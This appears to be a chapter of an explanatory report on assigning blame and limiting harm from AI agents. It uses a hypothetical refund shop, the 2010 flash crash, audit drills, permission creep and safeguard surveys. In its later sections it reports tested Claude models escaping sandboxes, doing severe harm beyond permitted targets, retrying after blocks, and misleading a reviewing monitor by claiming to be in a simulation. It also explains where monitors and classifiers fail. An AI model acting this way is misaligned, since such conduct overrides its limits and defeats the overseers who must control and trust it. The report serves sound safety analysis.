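These tests also depend on a rule for assigning blame. Suppose one of the shop's agents misreads a courier's report and writes that a kettle arrived broken. A second agent, whose job is to check such claims, approves the claim. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the error lies with the agent that misread the report, because it made the earliest decisive mistake that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the shop could still have avoided the bad refund until the checker missed the error. Both rules are sensible, but they give different answers from the same log, so the owner has to choose one before using the log to assign blame, preferably before the first dispute.

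The open internet connection came from what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between it and Irregular. The transcripts contain thousands of Claude's actions, but presumably nothing about which company was supposed to check the connection. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good way to get things fixed but doesn't settle who was to blame. METR's investigation, initially set for eight weeks, includes access to Anthropic's employees as well as its transcripts, and the company will let those employees share confidential information.

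### The Flash Crash and the audit trail that followed

Financial regulators have spent heavily on this problem. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and soon recovered most of the sudden loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. An automatic five-second pause in the main futures market stopped the fall there without anyone needing to know the cause.

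The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took nearly five months to produce a theory of the May 2010 flash crash. They had no single record of who had ordered what, so they had to collect data from many exchanges and firms and fit it together. Their joint report, published on 30 September 2010, traced the start of the crash to a fund company's automated program. The program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price.

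Investigators took months to reconstruct the 2010 flash crash, and their report that year did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015, US prosecutors brought the first criminal charges over the crash, accusing him of contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. Economists still disagree about what caused the crash, including how much difference he made.

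In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for a share or option from the customer through every broker and exchange until the order is completed or cancelled, much as a case number tracks a refund through several agents. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Its operator budgeted about $250 million for 2024, not counting what brokers spend on their own reporting.

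The audit trail is designed for reconstructing events after they happen. Brokers have until the next morning to report, and regulators don't get corrected data until the fifth trading day, so nobody could use it to notice a crash in progress. SEC staff used it to study the GameStop trading frenzy of January 2021. Their report came out that October, almost nine months later, although it covered broader questions than who had traded what.

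The audit trail also doesn't cover futures, which both the fund company's program and Sarao were trading. If the same crash happened again, regulators could reconstruct its effect on shares much faster, but they would have to look elsewhere for the orders they blamed for it.

### Audit drills

The regulators found out how long a reconstruction would take only after the market had crashed. A company can find out earlier with an *audit drill*. Someone plants a failure and keeps a private note of what they did. The people who normally watch for failures and investigate them then have to work out what happened from the record.

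For its drill, the shop could set up twelve test customers whose cards belong to the shop, and plant a false courier report that makes the agent refund twelve undamaged kettles in one afternoon. The results might look like this:

| What the shop measures | Result |
|---|---|
| First bad refund until somebody raises the alarm | 3 hours |
| Alarm until the agent loses its access | 30 minutes |
| Planted refunds that the investigators found | 9 of 12 |
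| Good refunds that they listed as bad | 1 |
| Cause they named | The refund agent misread its policy (wrong) |

The first two rows add up to a measured value for "hours until stopped", which until now has been a guess. Under the large retailer's tighter limits, three and a half hours would mean a loss of up to $7,000. The last row matters because staff who blamed the policy would rewrite it, and the next false courier report would still get through.

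When an error is planted deliberately, the cause of the failure is known, so investigators' answers are easy to grade. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the 2025 test, also uses planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known culprit and a known step where the error occurred.

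Planted failures can be too easy to find, though. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs from one agent system. A simple program that scored each step separately by the words in it picked the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, did so in 58.8 per cent of runs. In all but one of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error because of how the makers had inserted it. Xu and Gao trained models on these runs that scored almost 100 per cent, but the scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

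Xu and Gao also used another benchmark that contained both planted and natural failures. The word-based program beat GPT-4.1 on the planted failures, by 65.7 to 48.1 per cent, but lost on the natural ones, by 20.0 to 54.5. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of task involved, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Still, an organization that tunes its monitoring only on planted failures could end up with a monitor that finds those but misses natural ones. It can reduce this risk by letting the agent continue normally after the planted error, checking that a simple word search can't find the error, and replaying real failures from its own past.

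It also needs more drills than it might expect. The table assumes that the drills are independent tests and that the staff catch every planted failure. The right-hand column gives the lowest detection rate compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence.

| Drills, all caught | True detection rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Few organisations will run 59 drills with people. Software can repeatedly test the automatic parts, such as whether an alert goes off, while staff carry out a handful of full investigations. On some days the organiser should announce a drill without planting a failure, to count how often people report one that isn't there.

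Some drills should test the record itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends stating what a test should establish before causing the fault, and the faults it includes are crashes between an outside action and the entry that confirms it. In the shop, the organiser could stop the agent just after the bank sends £30 and see whether the investigators find the unfinished entry and ask the bank about it. In another drill, the organiser could remove an entry from a copy of the tamper-evident log. The organiser could also bypass the gateway and send one refund through the bank's website, to test whether anyone compares the log with the bank statement.

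## What the limits cost and why they loosen

Suppose the courier moves its tracking service to a new web address, which the shop's network rules block. Until somebody changes the rules, the agent can't check claims about damage in transit, and employees have to handle them. In NetFoundry's *2026 State of Secure AI Access* (2026), a survey of 200 security and technology leaders at large US organisations, a single network change took eight days on average from request to completion. At ten claims a day, the shop's staff would handle 80 of them by hand. (NetFoundry sells networking software, so it has a reason to publicise slow changes.)

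Limits also take work to set up and maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Hardening a whole company takes far more work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

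Limits also leave some tasks unfinished. Muruaga's gateway cut completion by 13.9 percentage points when nobody could approve requests, and by 8.6 when somebody could. Suppose the large retailer's agent handles 100,000 claims a year and its limits leave 13.9 per cent of them unfinished. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends six minutes on each, the extra work costs $41,700 a year. The limits are worth that if they prevent a $12 million failure that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, an expected annual loss of $240,000. They break even when the chance is about one in 290. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is only $12,000, and the limits cost more than they save on average.

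Some limits have much smaller drawbacks. A $100 ceiling on refunds affects only customers owed more than that, so a retailer can adopt it without knowing how likely a disaster is.

### Asking a person to approve each action

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

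A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic tested users' attention to approval requests more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier checks each proposed action in place of the user.

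| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Using both would have helped very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

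The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. Somebody protecting their own database would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for any company that relies on approvals. An employee who approves 20 refunds an hour reaches 50 approvals in two and a half hours. If the employee then caught bad refunds at the testers' late rate, 19 out of 20 bad refunds would go through, each logged under the employee's name.

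A structural limit such as sandboxing can save some of the human effort that limits otherwise require, because the agent doesn't need to ask permission for actions that can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session with 60 requests would have about ten, few enough for a person to read properly.

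### Why permissions accumulate

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it stops, and someone complains within minutes. An unneeded permission may cause no trouble for years. People therefore add permissions while they are trying to finish something, and hardly anyone has a reason to remove them afterwards.

Claude Code's settings show how quickly this happens. If a user gets tired of approving a test program written in Python and adds a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", the agent can then write a Python program that deletes the user's files and run it without asking. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules like the Python one, which allow nearly as much. If those are shares of all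 active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent do practically anything on the machine. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

These counts show what people granted but don't measure how much of it the agents used. They also come from developers, who may be more impatient with prompts than people in an accounts department.

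Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is running, because they would let commands skip the classifier. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would address the cause, because forgotten permissions would then lapse.

Organisations put off restricting agents for similar reasons. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

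### What the surveys measured

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of organisations let AI agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 per cent can audit every action. The figures, which circulated in October 2026, come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets by Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into separate parts.

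The 70 per cent of respondents said that they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. That is weaker than it sounds, because a company that lets an agent reset staff passwords but has people approve everything else would count. If 70 per cent have handed over new decisions and 51 per cent can't audit every action, both are true of between 21 and 51 per cent of respondents.

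Other companies that sell security products have published similar surveys. TechInformed reported that Cequence commissioned one from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, which questioned 202 decision-makers. Delinea, which sells identity software, surveyed leaders about rules for access to data, according to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026). In all three surveys, respondents answered a general question much more positively than a specific one.

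| Survey for | General question | Specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 84% can see how AI systems access data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Cequence | 94% are confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents only the access they need |
| Delinea | 99.7% have a formal policy on what data AI may access | About 51% check access against the policy in real time |

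All three sponsors benefit if companies feel unprepared, and the respondents were describing their own organisations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gaps between respondents' confidence and their companies' practices are more convincing, because the same people gave both answers. A manager who is confident that agents have only the access they need, but whose company gives them broad permanent permissions, has probably never checked what those agents can access.

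In Illumio's survey, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25 per cent named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey carried by Business Wire, 53 per cent of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones, and only 13 per cent reported fully autonomous agents. These results are less alarming than Illumio's headline, and the two surveys may describe many of the same companies.

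### When safer agents get more freedom

A company that trusts its safeguards will usually let its agents do more. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, give the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose sandbox makes a fully automatic mode acceptable. Anthropic likewise presents sandboxing as a way to let Claude work more independently. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four auto-mode sessions open at once and checks on them only when needed.

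Limits can reduce the damage from each failure and still increase the total damage if they lead companies to run more agents. Suppose a sandbox cuts the damage from one failure by 80 per cent, and a company responds by running ten agents instead of one. If each agent fails as often as before, the expected total damage doubles.

Anthropic's own data give a rough idea of the trade-off. Among Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Seriously harmful meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. If those rates held for every session, 100 manual sessions would include about six with serious harm, and 400 auto-mode sessions would include nearly ten. An engineer who ran four auto-mode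 sessions instead of one manual session would therefore cause more harm in total but much less per session.

The real rates must be far lower, because these sessions had already attracted suspicion. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Nobody seems to have measured whether total harm rises when a company adopts containment. Because it might, a company has reason to set a limit for all its agents together, like the daily cap on the retailer's 50 copies, as well as one for each agent.

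### The case for judgement and monitoring

People use agents for work that they can't fully specify beforehand. An agent that needs a new permission for each unexpected step is little better than an ordinary script, but an agent with enough access to handle surprises also has enough to do harm. Huang and Zhou accept that tighter containment makes agents less capable. They say the designer's central problem is to find the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

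Many harmful actions also fit within any permissions that would let the agent work. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A permission to delete branches doesn't depend on what the user meant. A stricter rule could limit the agent to jobs the user owns, but somebody would have to foresee the problem and write a similar rule for every other tool.

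Sandboxes have the same weakness. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company revised its designs after failures along outbound routes it had permitted. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agents attacked real people and organisations through internet access they had been given on purpose.

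A monitor can take the user's request into account. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. It also stopped Claude from creating an account with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. In the second case, a behavioural safeguard enforced least privilege without anyone having to write a rule about billing.

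Models that behave better also need to be stopped less often. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In other tasks that could be completed only by breaking out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

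Resistance to prompt injection has improved as well. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and none succeeded with auto mode on. FIDES and CaMeL also came close to zero in their tests, but they left far more ordinary tasks unfinished. However, the attackers had tuned the 72 scenarios against an older Claude model and couldn't adjust them to auto mode. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the true success rate for new ones could still be about one in 25.

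### Would monitors have stopped Claude's break-ins?

Anthropic ran its monitors over the records of the three break-ins it had first disclosed. None of the monitors was active when the break-ins happened.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
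| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review that reads the model's reasoning | Missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, about 50% flagged | Caught |

The new live monitors halt runs that unexpectedly reach the internet. They also look for attempts to escape a test environment and block the action before it runs. Anthropic reports that the monitors catch these behaviours reliably but gives no rate. It built them in response to the incidents, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would handle a different kind of misbehaviour.

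The classifiers that block hacking requests reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before Claude had done anything wrong, so they would have prevented the incidents by stopping the tests altogether. Anthropic switches them off for security testing because they flag so much of it. Structural limits also lead to lost work.

Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three incidents. Its low blocking rate for the research model may be due to an instruction not to block legitimate hacking exercises, since that run closely resembled one.

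The review missed Mythos 5's activity because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and classed the activity as allowed. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, the results and the user's messages, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent. Auto mode was less exposed to this problem because Anthropic had withheld the agent's explanations from its classifier, so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

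Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same review caught the research model largely because the model's reasoning described the harm it had done. Without that description, the monitor would probably have missed the incident, since the harm was hard to see from the actions alone. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and act if either raises an alarm.

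### What the monitors leave over

Monitors miss some dangerous actions. In the March tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

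Anthropic could have made auto mode stricter by using only its fast first stage, which missed just 6.6 per cent of those cases but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4 per cent but let more of the dangerous actions through. Monitoring therefore also involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

An agent can also try again after a block. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the points where auto mode would have stopped it, the model often tried something similar. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has blocked an action will usually block a near copy of it, and Mythos 5 made only simple changes.

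A model's own caution can loosen for the same reasons that permissions do. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises in accepting failure and one without them. The training of the second version also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This kind of loosening is harder to see than a raised refund ceiling, because a model's tolerance for risk is not listed in its settings.

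### Matching the safeguard to the action

Anthropic relies on both kinds of safeguard. It believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it admits that it had been relying largely on that single layer. It also says that secure infrastructure will always be just one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. Supporters of strict limits can accept all of this and disagree mainly about how much more authority a company may give an AI system when its monitors improve.

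The answer depends on the action. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Their design always refuses the most dangerous, automatically allows the harmless, and sends the rest to a person. For the shop, this might give:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer when a parcel will arrive | Yes, with a second message | Small | The agent's judgement, with a log |
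| Refund £30 | Sometimes | At most £100 | A ceiling in the payment system and a daily cap |
| Refund £2,000 to a business customer | Sometimes | Large | A person approves that one refund |
| Send the customer list outside the company | No | Very large | The agent has no permission to do it |
| Delete the backups | No | Possibly the whole business | A separate login |

A monitor that reads the log the next morning is good enough for the first row but useless for the fourth, because the list would already be gone. A safeguard against irreversible harm has to stop the action before it happens, and if it misses even a few per cent of such actions, the shop needs another safeguard as well.

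The approvals in the third row work only if they are rare and the person's decision controls the payment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that prevents the action. It also recommends always requiring approval for a set of actions, however well the agent has performed. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

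A second safeguard adds most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of bad refunds. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 per cent. But if both rely on the agent's explanation, a misleading one can get past both, and together they can still miss the full 10 per cent. The payment system's £100 ceiling doesn't depend on the explanation, so it also limits the refunds that both monitors miss.
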